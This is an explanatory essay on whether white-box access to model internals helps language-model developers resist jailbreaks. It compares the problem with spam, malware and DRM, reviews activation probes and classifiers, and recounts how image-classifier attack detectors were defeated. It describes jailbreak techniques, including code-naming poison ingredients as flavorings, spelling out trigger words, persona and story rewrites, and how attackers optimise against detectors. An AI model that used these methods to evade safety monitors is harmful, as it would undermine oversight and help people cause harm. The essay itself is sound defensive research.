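# Does white-box access to model internals give language-model defenders a new advantage?

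## What does a language-model developer see that spam, malware and DRM defenders did not?

A large language model is a program that continues text. It answers a question piece by piece, using billions of numbers, called weights, that its developer set by training it on a very large body of writing. Companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google sell access to these models. A model that can explain how vaccines work may also be able to explain how to spread a disease, so developers train their models to refuse some requests. Some users look for inputs, called jailbreaks, that get past the refusals, and developers try to stop them.

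Email providers fought spam, antivirus companies fought malware (viruses and other hostile software), and film and music companies fought copying with digital rights management (DRM), which lets a customer play a file but not duplicate it. In those fields, attackers mostly used tools that the defenders did not control. But a person who misuses a hosted language model uses the developer's model on the developer's computers. The developer can read the numbers the model computes while it writes a harmful answer, and can alter the model itself. This ability to read, and usually change, a model's weights and internal states is called white-box access. The user has black-box access, which means they can only send inputs and see outputs.

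It is an open question whether this difference gives defenders a lasting advantage, partly because spam, malware and DRM defenders saw more of their opponents' tools than this simple contrast implies.

### Spam

A statistical spam filter gives a weight to each word in a message and to other features, such as details of its headers. The weight is positive if the feature is more common in spam and negative if it is more common in legitimate mail. The filter adds up the weights and blocks the message if the total passes a set value. A spammer can therefore lower the total by adding words that are common in legitimate mail.

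In *Good Word Attacks on Statistical Spam Filters* (2005), Lowd and Meek measured how many words a spammer must add to a blocked message to get it past a filter. They trained two popular types of filter, naive Bayes and maximum entropy, on 500,000 messages that Hotmail volunteers had labelled as spam or legitimate. A spammer with no access to the filter, working only from public collections of text, needed about 112 added words to get half of the blocked spam past naive Bayes and 149 for maximum entropy. With black-box access, the spammer needed only 59 and 20 words after roughly 3,000 to 4,000 test messages, and 29 and 9 after 60,000 to 70,000. Lowd and Meek thought it reasonable for someone with ten million messages to deliver to send 100,000 test emails, but considered even 10,000 possibly too many against a filter that guarded a thousand accounts. The maximum entropy filter missed 31%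 less spam than naive Bayes in ordinary conditions, but it was easier to beat with test messages because it put a lot of weight on a few features.

The operator of such a filter has white-box access to it and can read all of its roughly 290,000 weights, but that did not make the filter hard to beat. In Lowd and Meek's experiments, the only remedy that worked was to attack their own filters, add the resulting messages to the training data and retrain. Before retraining, the attacks got between 63% and nearly 100% of previously blocked spam past the filters. Afterwards, the filters performed about as well as they had with no attack. Lowd and Meek called these experiments preliminary, and the remedy depends on the operator retraining faster than spammers find new words.

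Spammers could also test their messages without revealing them to defenders. In *The Underground Economy of Spam*, Stone-Gross, Holz and colleagues studied Cutwail, a botnet (a network of hijacked computers under one controller) that rented out its capacity to spammers. Each of its control servers ran a private copy of SpamAssassin, a free, open-source filter. The system checked every new message template against that copy, and the customer could adjust the template until the filter no longer flagged it. The evidence from another botnet, Storm, is weaker. In *On the Spam Campaign Trail*, Kreibich, Kanich and colleagues found a template that went to only four addresses at large email providers, followed a few hours later by a modified version. They speculated that the operator was testing those providers' filters.

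Both studies were possible because researchers gained access to the attackers' systems. Kreibich and colleagues reverse-engineered Storm's communications and ran 16 of its bots in a controlled environment. Stone-Gross and colleagues persuaded hosting companies to shut down more than 20 Cutwail servers in August 2010 and obtained the contents of 16, with the botnet's source code and instruction manual. This is about as much access as defenders can get to an attacker's tool. But they had reached only half to two-thirds of the active control servers, and the botnet had already survived several earlier attempts to shut it down.

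The most systematic use of a captured tool was Judo, described by Pitsillidis, Levchenko and colleagues in *Botnet Judo*. It ran live spam bots in isolation, collected what they tried to send, and inferred the underlying template from about 1,000 messages, which a single bot produces in a few minutes. In most tests, filters built from one bot's output missed under 1% of the spam from other bots in the same network and blocked no legitimate mail. Judo treated the bots as black boxes because reverse-engineering each botnet's internal protocol took too much labor. As the paper notes, spammers could easily counter it by giving every bot a slightly different template, so that a filter learned from one bot would fail on the next.

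### Malware

Antivirus defenders have had an even better view, though of only one program at a time. An analyst who captures a malicious program can disassemble it, translating its machine code into readable instructions, and can watch it run in a sandbox, an isolated test computer. But analysts have usually done this after the program's release, and its author could still write a new version.

The malware author could also test that build against antivirus products before releasing it. The U.S. Department of Justice, in *Operator of Counter Antivirus Service "Scan4you" Sentenced to 14 Years in Prison*, described a service that ran from at least 2009 until 2016 and, for a fee, told customers whether antivirus products would detect their files. Unlike legitimate scanning services, Scan4you promised not to share uploads with antivirus companies. One customer tested malware there that thieves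 then used to steal about 40 million payment card numbers from a retailer's customers. Another built the service into the toolkit for Citadel, a malware strain that infected over 11 million computers. Similar services continued after Scan4you closed. In May 2025 American, Dutch and Finnish authorities seized four more domains, which the U.S. Department of Justice, in *Websites selling hacking tools to cybercriminals seized*, linked to known ransomware groups. Dutch police told The Record, a cybersecurity news site, that one of the services, AVCheck, was among the largest of its type.

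Some malware authors carelessly tested their programs where defenders could watch. In *Needles in a Haystack*, Graziano, Canali and colleagues searched past submissions to Anubis, a public sandbox, and found malware from famous targeted attacks that had been submitted months or even years before anyone identified those attacks. One of the researchers, writing for Cisco, said the collection held over 30 million samples from six years and that some authors had used the sandbox while still developing their programs. Defenders had the malware before its release but did not recognize it. A language-model developer who logs millions of conversations a day could likewise have records of an attack being prepared and not recognize them.

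### DRM

In DRM, the attacker can see inside the defender's program. The vendor writes a player that contains the secret keys to the film, then ships it to a customer who may want to take it apart. The standard theory of encryption assumed an attacker with black-box access, who can choose texts, have them encrypted and study the results, but cannot watch the encryption happen. In *A White-Box DES Implementation for DRM Applications* (2002), Chow, Eisen and colleagues argued that this assumption fails when the attacker owns the computer. Their attacker can trace the program step by step, look for keys in memory and alter intermediate results to see what changes. In a companion paper that August, Chow and colleagues called this the white-box attack context and noted that a simple debugger, a tool for pausing and examining software, is enough to see a key as it is used.

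Early designers of white-box cryptography proposed hiding the key in a network of scrambled lookup tables, and said they had no proof of how much protection this gave. *Cryptanalysis of White-Box DES Implementations with Arbitrary External Encodings* (Wyseur, Michiels and colleagues, 2007) gives an algorithm that extracts the key from implementations of this type. In a 2021 contest, entrants submitted 97 white-box implementations of a digital signature scheme, and attackers broke every one within two days.

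In DRM, the attacker had white-box access, whereas with a hosted language model the defender has it. The developer of an open-weight model is in the same position as the DRM vendor, because anyone can download the model's weights.

### Inside a language model

Software splits the input text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words from a fixed list, and replaces each token with a vector, an ordered list of numbers. The model passes these vectors through a series of layers, each of which updates every token's vector using information from the tokens before it. The model then uses the last token's vector from the final layer to compute a probability for every token on the list. The software picks a token, adds it to the text and runs the model again until the answer is complete.

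Activations are the vectors that a model computes at each layer for each token. Unlike weights, which stay fixed after training, activations change with the input. A small model with 32 layers and vectors of 4,096 numbers computes about 13 million of these numbers for a 100-token prompt. White-box access lets the developer read all of them, but none is labeled with what it represents.

One way to interpret these vectors is to treat each as a point in a space with 4,096 axes and look for directions that correspond to something recognizable. To find a direction for "this text is in French", a researcher can run many French and English sentences through the model, average each group's activations at some layer, and subtract one average from the other. The researcher can then measure how far any new activation extends along that direction.

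With two numbers in place of 4,096, an activation might be (2, 1) and a direction (0.6, 0.8), which has length 1. Multiplying the matching entries and adding the products gives the activation's extent along the direction, 2 × 0.6 + 1 × 0.8 = 2. Subtracting 2 times the direction leaves (0.8, −0.6), whose extent along it is zero. Adding 3 times the direction instead gives (3.8, 3.4), whose extent is 5. A developer can make either edit while the model is running and see whether its output changes. If removing the French direction stops the model from writing French, that is better evidence that the direction represents French than the averages alone, because a difference of averages picks up anything that separates the two groups, including food if all the French sentences came from cookbooks.

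The simplest detector that a developer can build on these numbers is an activation probe, a small classifier trained on a model's activations. In its plainest form, it multiplies each number by a learned weight, adds up the products and compares the total with a threshold. The spam filters that Lowd and Meek defeated did the same calculation, but on words that the spammer wrote and could add to at will. Someone attacking a hosted model can influence the activations only through text, and cannot see how the text changed them.

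### Refusal training and jailbreaks

A model trained only to continue text will continue harmful text as readily as any other. Developers therefore train it further on conversations, adjusting its weights so that it is more likely to answer ordinary requests helpfully and refuse harmful ones. This changes how the model responds but leaves much of what it learned earlier in place. Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial ML Problems Are Getting Harder to Solve and to Evaluate*, note that an attacker with the weights can use fine-tuning (further training) or pruning (deleting parts of the model) to obtain harmful information.

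A jailbreak is an input that makes a model give help that its developer trained it to refuse. Many successful jailbreaks look like ordinary persuasion. They assign the model a persona, spread a request over several turns, or use con artists' tricks. Programs that search for jailbreaks tend to produce strings of gibberish instead.

Researchers compare attacks by their attack success rate, the share of harmful requests for which an attack obtains a harmful answer. This is harder to measure than whether spam arrives, because an answer about a dangerous subject may be vague, wrong or useless. Researchers usually have another language model judge the answers, and Rando and colleagues list several problems with this. Many such judges count anything other than a refusal as a success, which inflates the rate. An attack that works on the defended model may also mislead the judge. A defense that filters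 answers in much the same way as the judge will score almost perfectly, even if it fails where the judge is wrong. Because a model that refuses everything has a success rate of zero, researchers also have to measure over-refusal, the refusal of harmless requests.

Rando and colleagues think all this makes the problem harder than its predecessors, and they see little hope of building defenses on principled foundations. They call the existing defenses ad hoc and are not surprised that the original evaluations of some overestimated their robustness, since nobody can formally analyze or quantify the security of such defenses. They also report a more optimistic view, that jailbreaks may be conceptually simpler than the problem of fooling image classifiers. On this view, a defended model only has to avoid certain behavior, while a classifier has to give the right label in every context.

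### What the developer can do

| Field | Who runs the tool | Who can inspect it | Who can test in private |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spam | The spammer, on hijacked computers | The spammer; researchers who capture bots or obtain servers | The spammer, on a private copy of a public filter |
| Malware | The attacker, on victims' computers | The author; analysts, usually after release | The author, through services that promise not to share files |
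| DRM | The customer, on a home computer | The customer, down to the keys in memory; the vendor knows the original design | The customer |
| Hosted language model | The developer, on its own servers | The developer, for every request | The developer; an outsider's trials on that model all pass through the developer's servers |

The last cell needs a qualification, because an outsider can practice in private on an open-weight model and then use the result on the hosted one. Even so, a hosted model produces its answers only on the developer's servers, whereas spammers and malware authors never needed the defender's computers to write a message or a program.

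First, a language-model developer can read activations. Judo's operators saw messages that a bot had finished writing, whereas a developer can examine the model's internal state before it answers and stop the answer before the user reads any of it. The developer can do this for successful attempts and for failed ones, which Scan4you's customers paid to keep hidden. These abilities are useful only if harm is detectable in the activations and attackers cannot learn to disguise it. Judo's operators had one advantage over the developer, which was a pure sample of what they wanted to block. A captured bot sends only spam, so they hardly ever blocked anything else. A language model serves students, nurses and would-be poisoners with the same weights, so a detector has to tell them apart.

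Language-model developers can change the model they study, whereas malware analysts could take a program apart but could not control the next version. When the developer of a hosted model replaces it, every user gets the new version at once, and nobody outside keeps the old one to experiment on. A DRM vendor could send out updated players, but customers could keep studying the copy they already had. Changing a model can also make it less useful to everyone, since training that suppresses harmful answers can lead it to refuse more harmless requests. Changes cause problems for outside researchers too. Rando and colleagues complain that companies update hosted models without announcing it, so nobody can repeat an experiment with confidence that the model is the same.

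Developers can also search for attacks before the attackers do. This is the least new of the three powers, because Lowd and Meek did it to their own spam filters. A developer with the weights can go further than an outsider by calculating how small changes to the input would shift the output, and using that to find an input that works. For images, this method found worst-case attacks more reliably than people did. It is harder to apply to text, because a word cannot change by a small amount. Rando and colleagues wrote in 2025 that people working by hand still outperformed automatic search on language models, and that defenders therefore could not automatically search for strong adaptive attacks, meaning attacks designed with knowledge of the defense they face. A developer can hire people to attack the model by hand before release, and they will find things that the automatic search misses,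 but the model will have many more users than testers, and the users will have more time.

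## Why might access to internals favour the defender?

A user can word the same harmful request in countless ways, such as a plain question, a scene in a play or a riddle. Training a model to refuse the first two may do little about the third. The strongest case for white-box access is that the developer no longer has to anticipate each wording, because a model has to compute much the same things to give the same harmful answer, however the user asks.

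### The case for an advantage

Zou, Phan and colleagues (2024) made this case in *Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers* for a fine-tuning method that pushes the activations behind harmful outputs away from their original values so that the model cannot complete the answer. They argued that the representation a model uses to write a harmful output, meaning the pattern of activations that carries its content, is "independent of any attack capable of eliciting it", so a defense aimed at that pattern would not depend on which attack was used. A developer cannot list every prompt that might elicit instructions for making a nerve agent but can collect examples of such instructions, and Zou and colleagues thought it enough to cover a well-defined set of outputs. By contrast, they said, adversarial training, which trains a model on known attacks, often fails against attacks missing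 from the training data.

Zou and colleagues also argued that an attacker has to keep influence over every step of a language model's answer, whereas an image classifier computes one label and has to be fooled only once. Suppose a detector had only a 1% chance of catching a harmful answer at any given token. If the chances were independent, a 500-token answer would escape detection with probability 0.99^500, or about 0.7%. They are unlikely to be independent, because a disguise that works on one sentence will probably work on the next, so the real probability will be higher, possibly much higher.

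Anthropic makes a similar claim about detection. Its January 2026 post, *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*, describes an activation probe that the company added to the safeguards on its model, Claude. According to the post, some activations signal harm before the model begins to answer, and while an attacker can trick the model's final output, "it's much harder to manipulate its internal representations". The post describes no experiment that tests this last claim on its own.

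Attackers of a hosted model also have no copy of the probe and cannot see its score, unlike the spammers who ran their own SpamAssassin. In Anthropic's design, a high score sends the conversation to a second, larger classifier rather than directly triggering a refusal, so a user normally cannot tell whether the probe flagged the conversation. Secrecy did not protect the spam filters Lowd and Meek studied, but the most efficient attacks on them took thousands of test messages, and a language-model developer could log all such messages.

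*The defender's advantage of interpretability* argues more broadly that research into how models work internally does more for safety than for capabilities.

### One request, from prompt to answer

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack that worked against an earlier version of Anthropic's safeguards. Attackers told the model to call chemical ingredients by innocent names such as "food flavorings", so a filter that read only the answer did not flag it. Suppose a user of a hosted model asks for a poison this way.

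Both the subject of the request and the instruction to use code names can affect the activations for the prompt's last token, so a probe might flag the request at this point, or the model might refuse. Otherwise, the model starts its answer and soon writes "flavoring". Someone reading the answer alone would think it was about cooking. But the activations must differ somewhere from those for a real recipe, because the model computes the probabilities of the next word from them. If they were identical, the model would go on to write quantities and temperatures that suit food, not the poison. A developer who reads the activations can therefore look for evidence that the answer's text does not contain.

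This reasoning guarantees only that the activations differ somewhere among millions of numbers. That difference may not resemble the one between plain requests for poison and for cake, which are probably the kind of examples the developer used to train the probe. The activations might represent the chemistry without representing that it is dangerous.

A model can refuse two requests with the same meaning by different internal routes. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2025) reports preliminary findings from an experiment in which researchers asked a Claude Haiku model how to make a bomb, spelling out the key word letter by letter. The model refused. Activations that stood for "bomb" fed activations that stood for harmful requests, and these led to the first word of the refusal. The researchers found nothing that stood for *making* a bomb, which had driven the refusal when they asked plainly.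 When they instead asked the harmless question of how to detect a bomb, with the same spelling, the model refused again, saying that it gave no advice on creating explosives. The experiment does not refute Zou and colleagues, whose claim concerns the representation behind an answer rather than that of a prompt, but it does count against assuming that each dangerous request has a single internal signature.

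### More information is not the same as harder to attack

The case for an advantage rests on two easily confused claims, that activations give a developer more information than text does and that attackers find activations harder to manipulate. The first doesn't guarantee the second. Lowd and Meek's maximum entropy filter, for example, was better than its rival in ordinary use but easier to beat.

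There is decent evidence that a probe on a model's activations can detect things that text classifiers miss. Cunningham and colleagues trained a probe on the activations of Claude Sonnet 4 and compared it with two separate language models that they had fine-tuned to classify conversation text, using about 7,000 exchanges written by people trying to break Anthropic's safeguards. The two text classifiers' rankings of the exchanges were more similar to each other than to the probe's, and averaging the probe's score with one text classifier's worked better than averaging the two text classifiers' scores. But the exchanges were a fixed set, so nobody could adjust an attack in response to the probe. Anthropic later had people attack a finished system, but that system combined the probe with a text classifier, so the results do not show how the probe would have done alone.

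*Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) offers a more direct comparison. The Google DeepMind researchers tested probes, which read a model's activations, against Gemini 2.5 Flash, a general-purpose language model instructed to classify requests for help with cyberattacks. Their chosen probe and Flash each missed 8.6% of short, plain requests. The probe did better than Flash when the researchers applied published jailbreaks to the requests, missing 2.4% against Flash's 8.7%, but worse when another model rewrote the requests as stories, missing 42% against Flash's 21%. Kramár and colleagues say that their techniques do not significantly reduce the success rate of adaptive attacks. However, their probe checked only the prompt, so this result does not test the argument that an attacker must keep control through every step of the answer.

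### Four conditions

For internal access to favor the defender, four things have to be true at once.

| Condition | An observation that would confirm it | An observation that would refute it |
|---|---|---|
| Harm shows in the activations | A probe separates harmful from harmless answers even when both groups share the same subjects, vocabulary and length | Probes on every layer do no better than chance at telling a model's harmful answers from harmless ones on the same subject |
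| Detection generalizes to new attacks | A detector trained before an attack existed flags most of the harmful answers that the attack obtains | The detector catches the attack types in its training data and misses a new type that gets the same answers |
| Attackers cannot optimize against it | Skilled attackers who know the design, with plenty of time, get through only by making the answers useless | A search finds inputs that keep the detector's score low and the answer harmful |
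| Acting on it costs little | The developer stops most harmful answers with no noticeable rise in refused harmless requests or computing bills | Any threshold that stops most attacks also blocks many students and professionals |

**Harm shows in the activations.** This argument requires a signal that tracks danger itself rather than words that tend to appear near it. A probe can score well by reacting to chemical names or the length of a typical jailbreak. To detect this, *Closing the Activation-Cone Blind Spot* (2026) proposes checking how a probe responds to token frequencies, truncated harmless queries and the length of an attack's template.

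The best support comes from Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025), who studied three open-weight models with 7 to 8 billion parameters in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*. For each model, they averaged the activations of refused harmful requests and, separately, of answered harmless requests. Harmful requests that the model had wrongly accepted were closer to the refused harmful average at the last token of the user's text, but closer to the answered harmless average at the last of the fixed tokens that the software adds after that text. Zhao and colleagues concluded that the models represent harm and refusal separately, and that some jailbreaks weaken the refusal signal while leaving the harm signal mostly intact.

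*JailbreakLens* (2024) had reported, less encouragingly, that jailbreak prompts shift a model's activations toward those of safe prompts. Zhao and colleagues' result suggests that both findings could be right, depending on which token researchers examine. *HARC* (2026) extends the measurement to the answer's tokens, on the hypothesis that recognition of harm may persist there after a jailbreak has bypassed refusal at the prompt. Such persistence would be closer to what Zou and colleagues had in mind.

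**Detection generalizes to new attacks.** An "attack-agnostic" defence should work against new attacks, but its protection can still depend on the type of harm. Zou and colleagues found that protection against one category of harm depended largely on how close it was to the categories in the training data, so a developer who left out a category would probably have weaker protection there. In *Understanding Jailbreak Success*, Ball, Kreuter and Panickssery extracted a single vector from the activations of one class of jailbreaks and used it to make quite different classes less effective. This suggests that those attacks share an internal mechanism, which gives some reason for optimism about new attacks.

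Detection can fail to generalize even when the model's internals contain the necessary information. Kramár and colleagues' simplest probe, which averaged a score over all the tokens of a prompt, missed 14% of short attacks and 99% of attacks buried in very long prompts full of code, because a few high scores barely change an average over hundreds of thousands of tokens. Their redesigned probe, which used the highest average within any short stretch of text, missed 3% of the long attacks without training on any long prompts. Researchers also have to count only attempts that obtained a harmful answer, as *Closing the Activation-Cone Blind Spot* recommends, because otherwise a detector can get credit for stopping attacks that would have failed without it.

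**Attackers cannot optimize against it.** This condition can hold only where the developer runs the model, since someone who downloads an open-weight model can leave the probe out. For a hosted model, it holds only if attackers learn too little from answers and refusals to get past the probe, or if every way past it ruins the answer. Disguising a request can make the answers worse. Cunningham and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4 a set of difficult science questions, and it got 74% right. Under two attacks that split up the question and obscured the answer, it got 32% and 49%. They took the gap between the two attacks as a warning that attackers could find others that reduce accuracy less. Those attacks were designed to get past classifiers that read text, so they don't show how much accuracy attackers would lose by disguising activations. Measuring that would require tests with attackers who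 are trying to do it. Zou and colleagues wrote that adversarial attacks can generally defeat probes easily. They credited the good results of their own probes to checking every token of the answer, and noted that they had tested them only against attackers who did not know about them.

**Probing a model's internals takes little compute.** A probe needs about two arithmetic operations for each activation it reads. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that a probe on all 46 layers of Gemma 3 27B, an open-weight Google model, needs about 377,000 operations per token, while running even a small separate model with 4 billion weights needs about 8 billion, roughly 20,000 times as many.

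False alarms are harder to limit, especially when a probe checks every token. If a probe wrongly flags one harmless token in 10,000, and the errors are independent, it will interrupt about 5% of harmless 500-token answers. Cunningham and colleagues reduce this problem by averaging the probe's score over neighboring tokens, so that one stray score cannot stop an answer. In Zou and colleagues' tests, probes and circuit breakers each raised one model's refusal rate on a set of ordinary conversations from 2.2% to 6.2%.

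Even a much lower rate can overwhelm the developer with false alarms, because harmful requests are rare. Suppose 100 of a model's 10 million daily conversations are dangerous, and a detector catches all of them but wrongly flags 0.1% of the rest. It will flag about 10,100 conversations a day, about 99% of them harmless. When Kramár and colleagues set the threshold for their probes, they counted a false alarm on an ordinary request as ten times as bad as a missed attack.

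## What happened when image classifiers used internal features to detect attacks?

Before language-model developers looked for signs of attack in a neural network's activations, researchers had tried it with image classifiers, which sort pictures into categories such as "cat" and "truck". They published a series of detectors in 2017 and 2018. The detectors did well in their designers' tests, but attackers who took them into account could usually evade them.

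### Adversarial examples

An adversarial example is an input that someone has changed slightly so that a classifier gets it wrong. For example, a person still sees a cat in an altered photo, but the network labels it a truck. Researchers measure the size of the change as a distance. The L2 distance is the square root of the sum of the squared changes to each pixel value. The L∞ distance is the largest change to any one pixel value.

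An attacker with white-box access to the classifier can compute how its output would shift if each pixel became slightly brighter or darker. The attacker can use this list of effects, called the gradient, to choose which way to change each pixel to favor the wrong label. One explanation of why such small changes work is that their effects add up. A color photo of 32 by 32 pixels contains 3,072 values. If a barely visible change to each value moves the network's score by 0.005 toward the wrong label, the total is about 15. This can't be the whole explanation, because researchers have constructed classes of images for which it fails.

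Adversarial examples made for one network often fool another trained separately, a property called transferability. An attacker without the weights can therefore develop adversarial examples on a substitute network.

Carlini and Wagner (2017) wrote in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected* that no defense had yet made networks label adversarial examples correctly. Many researchers had turned to detecting and rejecting the altered images, which looked easier.

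### Four detectors that read hidden layers

Some detectors examined the image itself. Others examined activations in the hidden layers between the input and the final label, on the theory that an altered image would produce abnormal activations even if it looked normal to a person.

Metzen, Genewein and colleagues (2017), in *On Detecting Adversarial Perturbations*, attached a small second network to a hidden layer of a classifier. They made an adversarial copy of every training image and trained the second network to tell copies from originals, leaving the classifier unchanged. The second network outputs an estimate of the probability that an image is adversarial. It is close to an activation probe, but has several layers instead of the simplest probe's one.

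The detector's test used CIFAR-10, a set of small color photos of ten kinds of object. Half the test images were adversarial, so guessing would have been right 50% of the time. The classifier labeled 91.3% of ordinary photos correctly. When attacks cut that accuracy below 30%, the detector was right more than 80% of the time, and when they cut it below 10%, the detector was right more than 90% of the time. A detector trained on a strong attack usually worked on a similar weaker one, but a detector trained on a weak attack worked less reliably on a similar stronger one.

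*Detecting Adversarial Samples from Artifacts* (Feinman, Curtin and colleagues, 2017) used two scores. The first measures how close an image is to training images of its predicted class, based on activations in the last hidden layer. If the classifier labels an image "truck", the detector compares the image's activations with those of every truck in the training data, and each truck at distance d adds exp(−d²/σ²) to the score, where σ sets how quickly the contribution fades with distance. With σ = 1, a truck at distance 0.5 adds 0.78 and one at distance 3 adds about 0.0001, so a low total means the image is far from the training trucks. The second score measures how much the classifier's answers vary over 50 runs, each with a random part of the network switched off (a technique known as dropout).

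Feinman and colleagues reported the area under the ROC curve (AUC), the probability that a randomly chosen adversarial image gets a more suspicious score than a randomly chosen harmless one. Guessing gives 50%. Their combined detector scored 92.6% on MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits, and 85.5% and 90.2% on two other standard image datasets, CIFAR-10 and SVHN. Some of the harmless images had random noise added, so the detector was not just flagging every altered image.

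Measuring crowding can miss an abnormal image that has as many close neighbors as a normal one. *Characterizing Adversarial Subspaces Using Local Intrinsic Dimensionality* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2018) instead measured how quickly the number of neighbors grows with distance. If points lie evenly on a line, doubling the radius doubles the number of neighbors. On a flat sheet it quadruples the number, and in a solid it multiplies it by eight, so the growth rate gives the number of dimensions the points occupy. Ordinary images should occupy relatively few dimensions. An adversarial change can use any direction in pixel space, so it should push the image into a region with more.

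To estimate this number for an image, the detector finds the image's k nearest neighbors in a small batch of ordinary images, using distances r₁ to rₖ between activations, and computes −1 divided by the average of log(rᵢ/rₖ). Neighbors at distances 0.2, 0.5, 0.8 and 1 give an estimate of 1.6. Neighbors at 0.7, 0.8, 0.9 and 1 give 5.8, because most of them are almost as far away as the farthest one. Ma and colleagues computed the estimate at every layer and trained a simple classifier on the results. Against the strongest attack they tried, its AUC was 99.2% on MNIST, 98.9% on CIFAR-10 and 97.6% on SVHN. When they trained it only on the simplest attack, its AUC against the strongest was still 93.3% on CIFAR-10, which seemed to show that detection could generalize to new attacks.

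Lee, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks*, averaged the activations of the training images in each category and measured how much images vary around those averages. Their detector measures how far a new image's activations are from the nearest average using the Mahalanobis distance, which scales differences by the usual variation. Suppose a layer had only two activations, which varied independently with standard deviations of 2 and 0.5. An image that differed from the average by 2 on only the first activation would be at distance 1, and an image that differed by 2 on only the second would be at distance 4. The formula also accounts for activations that tend to rise and fall together. If f(x) is the image's activation vector, μ the category average and Σ the covariance matrix, the squared distance is (f(x)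 − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (f(x) − μ).

Lee and colleagues combined the distances from all the layers. With a threshold that accepted 95% of ordinary CIFAR-10 images, their detector caught 95.8% of the images made with an attack by Carlini and Wagner, compared with 82.9% for Ma and colleagues' method. *Revisiting JBShield* (2026) applies the same distance to a language model's activations to flag jailbreak prompts.

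### Including the detector in the attack

Metzen and colleagues had already tested an attacker who had the weights of both the classifier and the detector. An ordinary attacker looks for a small change that makes the classifier's error as large as possible. This one maximizes (1 − σ) × (classifier's error) + σ × (detector's error), where σ is now the share of effort that goes into fooling the detector. For some values of σ, the classifier's accuracy fell below 30% while the detector did little better than guessing. They then trained a detector on fresh attacks of this kind, and it was right more than 70% of the time for every value of σ. This was an improvement only against the type of attack it had trained on.

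Carlini and Wagner tested ten detectors from seven papers, including Metzen and colleagues' and both of Feinman and colleagues', against three kinds of attacker. Even against the first, who did not know there was a detector, six of the ten were much less effective than people had believed, because Carlini and Wagner used a stronger attack than the original papers had. Metzen and colleagues' detector caught 99% of images from simple attacks, but the best version Carlini and Wagner could train caught 81% of those from the stronger attack and wrongly flagged 28% of ordinary photos. Feinman and colleagues' density score did worse. On CIFAR-10, the adversarial image was in a *more* crowded region than the original photo 80% of the time.

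The second attacker had the weights of both the classifier and the detector, and got past all ten detectors. Carlini and Wagner measured how much more the attacker had to change the image to evade each detector. For Metzen and colleagues' detector, the average L2 distance rose 34%, from 0.169 to 0.227, and the changes were still invisible. For the density score on MNIST, it rose from 2.05 to 3.81, enough that people could begin to notice something odd.

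The third attacker had the classifier's weights but not the detector, and knew only the detector's type and how the defender had trained it. This attacker trained a copy of the detector on separate data and attacked the copy. On MNIST, images that fooled a copy of Metzen and colleagues' detector also fooled the real one 84% of the time, or 98% of the time with 28% more distortion.

All ten detectors had the same weakness. A detector calculates its score from the same pixels as the classifier, so an attacker who can search for pixels that fool one can search for pixels that fool both. Fewer images fool both, but with images attackers could usually still find one. Detectors that were themselves neural networks did worst, which Carlini and Wagner found unsurprising, since such a detector is another classifier to fool.

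Some detectors also relied on quirks of a particular dataset. One of the ten looked for unusual pixel patterns and worked well on MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits. Carlini and Wagner traced its success to the blank border around each digit, where ordinary images almost never have ink but typical attacks left faint marks. An attacker could evade the detector by leaving the border alone. On CIFAR-10, which has no such border, the method found no difference between adversarial and ordinary images. Carlini and Wagner concluded that no known property distinguished the two in general. A language-model probe that reacts to chemical names would have a similar problem.

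### Attacks that fail for the wrong reason

These results made the adaptive attack, designed with knowledge of the defense, the standard test. In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) specify that the attacker starts once the defense is complete and is limited only by the rules the defender sets, such as a maximum distance between the original and altered images. If the defender then changes the defense, the attacker can adapt to the new version.

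But an adaptive attack can fail because it was badly designed. Carlini and Wagner first attacked the dropout score with the same kind of combined objective that had beaten other detectors, and the detector still caught 60% of the images. They found that the objective varied over too wide a range for the search to work, wrote a different one, and succeeded 98% of the time. Dropout was still the only one of the ten defenses they didn't consider completely broken. Because the network changed at random on each run, the attacker needed images that fooled many versions of it. On CIFAR-10 this took about five times as much distortion, though people still couldn't see the changes.

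Athalye and colleagues studied defenses that appear to work because they spoil the attacker's gradient, an effect they call obfuscated gradients. *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023), a textbook, describes three versions. A defense may include a step, such as rounding, that has no useful gradient. It may change the input or the network at random, so the gradient differs between runs. Or it may pass the input through so many repeated computations that the gradient becomes too small or too large to use. In each case, adversarial images may still exist, and the attacker has only lost one way of finding them. Athalye and colleagues at least partly circumvented seven of the nine defenses they examined from a leading 2018 conference.

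Researchers responded by testing their own defenses with adaptive attacks, but these tests still missed weaknesses. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) circumvented all thirteen defenses they examined, which had been published at the field's three main conferences and whose designers had all attempted such tests. Some attack strategies worked on several defenses, but none worked on all thirteen. Tramèr and colleagues concluded that adaptive attacks cannot be automated, because each defense needs its own.

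This makes Ma and colleagues' detector hard to judge. They attacked it themselves by adding its dimension estimate to the attacker's objective, and the attack failed on at least 95.7% of images in every dataset. They also said that their main aim was to describe adversarial images, not to offer a pure defense. Lu, Chen and Yu (2018), in *On the Limitation of Local Intrinsic Dimensionality*, soon found that the estimate was ineffective for adversarial images made on a different network. An attacker can make such images without access to the detector or an objective designed to evade it, so the earlier failure is better evidence that the attack was weak than that the detector was robust.

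### Why detecting is nearly as hard as classifying

Tramèr (2021), in *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them*, proved that spotting an altered image is equivalent to labeling it correctly, apart from the computing time needed and a factor of two in distance. Researchers had mostly assumed that spotting one was easier.

Tramèr defines a detector as a classifier that may also reject an input. A detector is robust on a photo up to distance ε if it labels the original correctly and either correctly labels or rejects each altered version within ε. Tramèr showed how to turn any detector robust up to ε into a classifier that never rejects and is robust up to ε/2.

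Suppose a detector is robust up to distance 8, and an attacker alters a cat photo by at most 4. The new classifier runs the detector on the altered photo. If the detector gives a label, that label is correct, because the altered photo is within 8 of the original. If the detector rejects the photo, the classifier searches all the images within 4 of it for one that the detector accepts, and copies that image's label. At least one such image exists, because the original photo is within 4 and the detector accepts it. Any image the search finds is within 4 of the altered photo, and therefore within 8 of the original, so the detector must have labeled it "cat".

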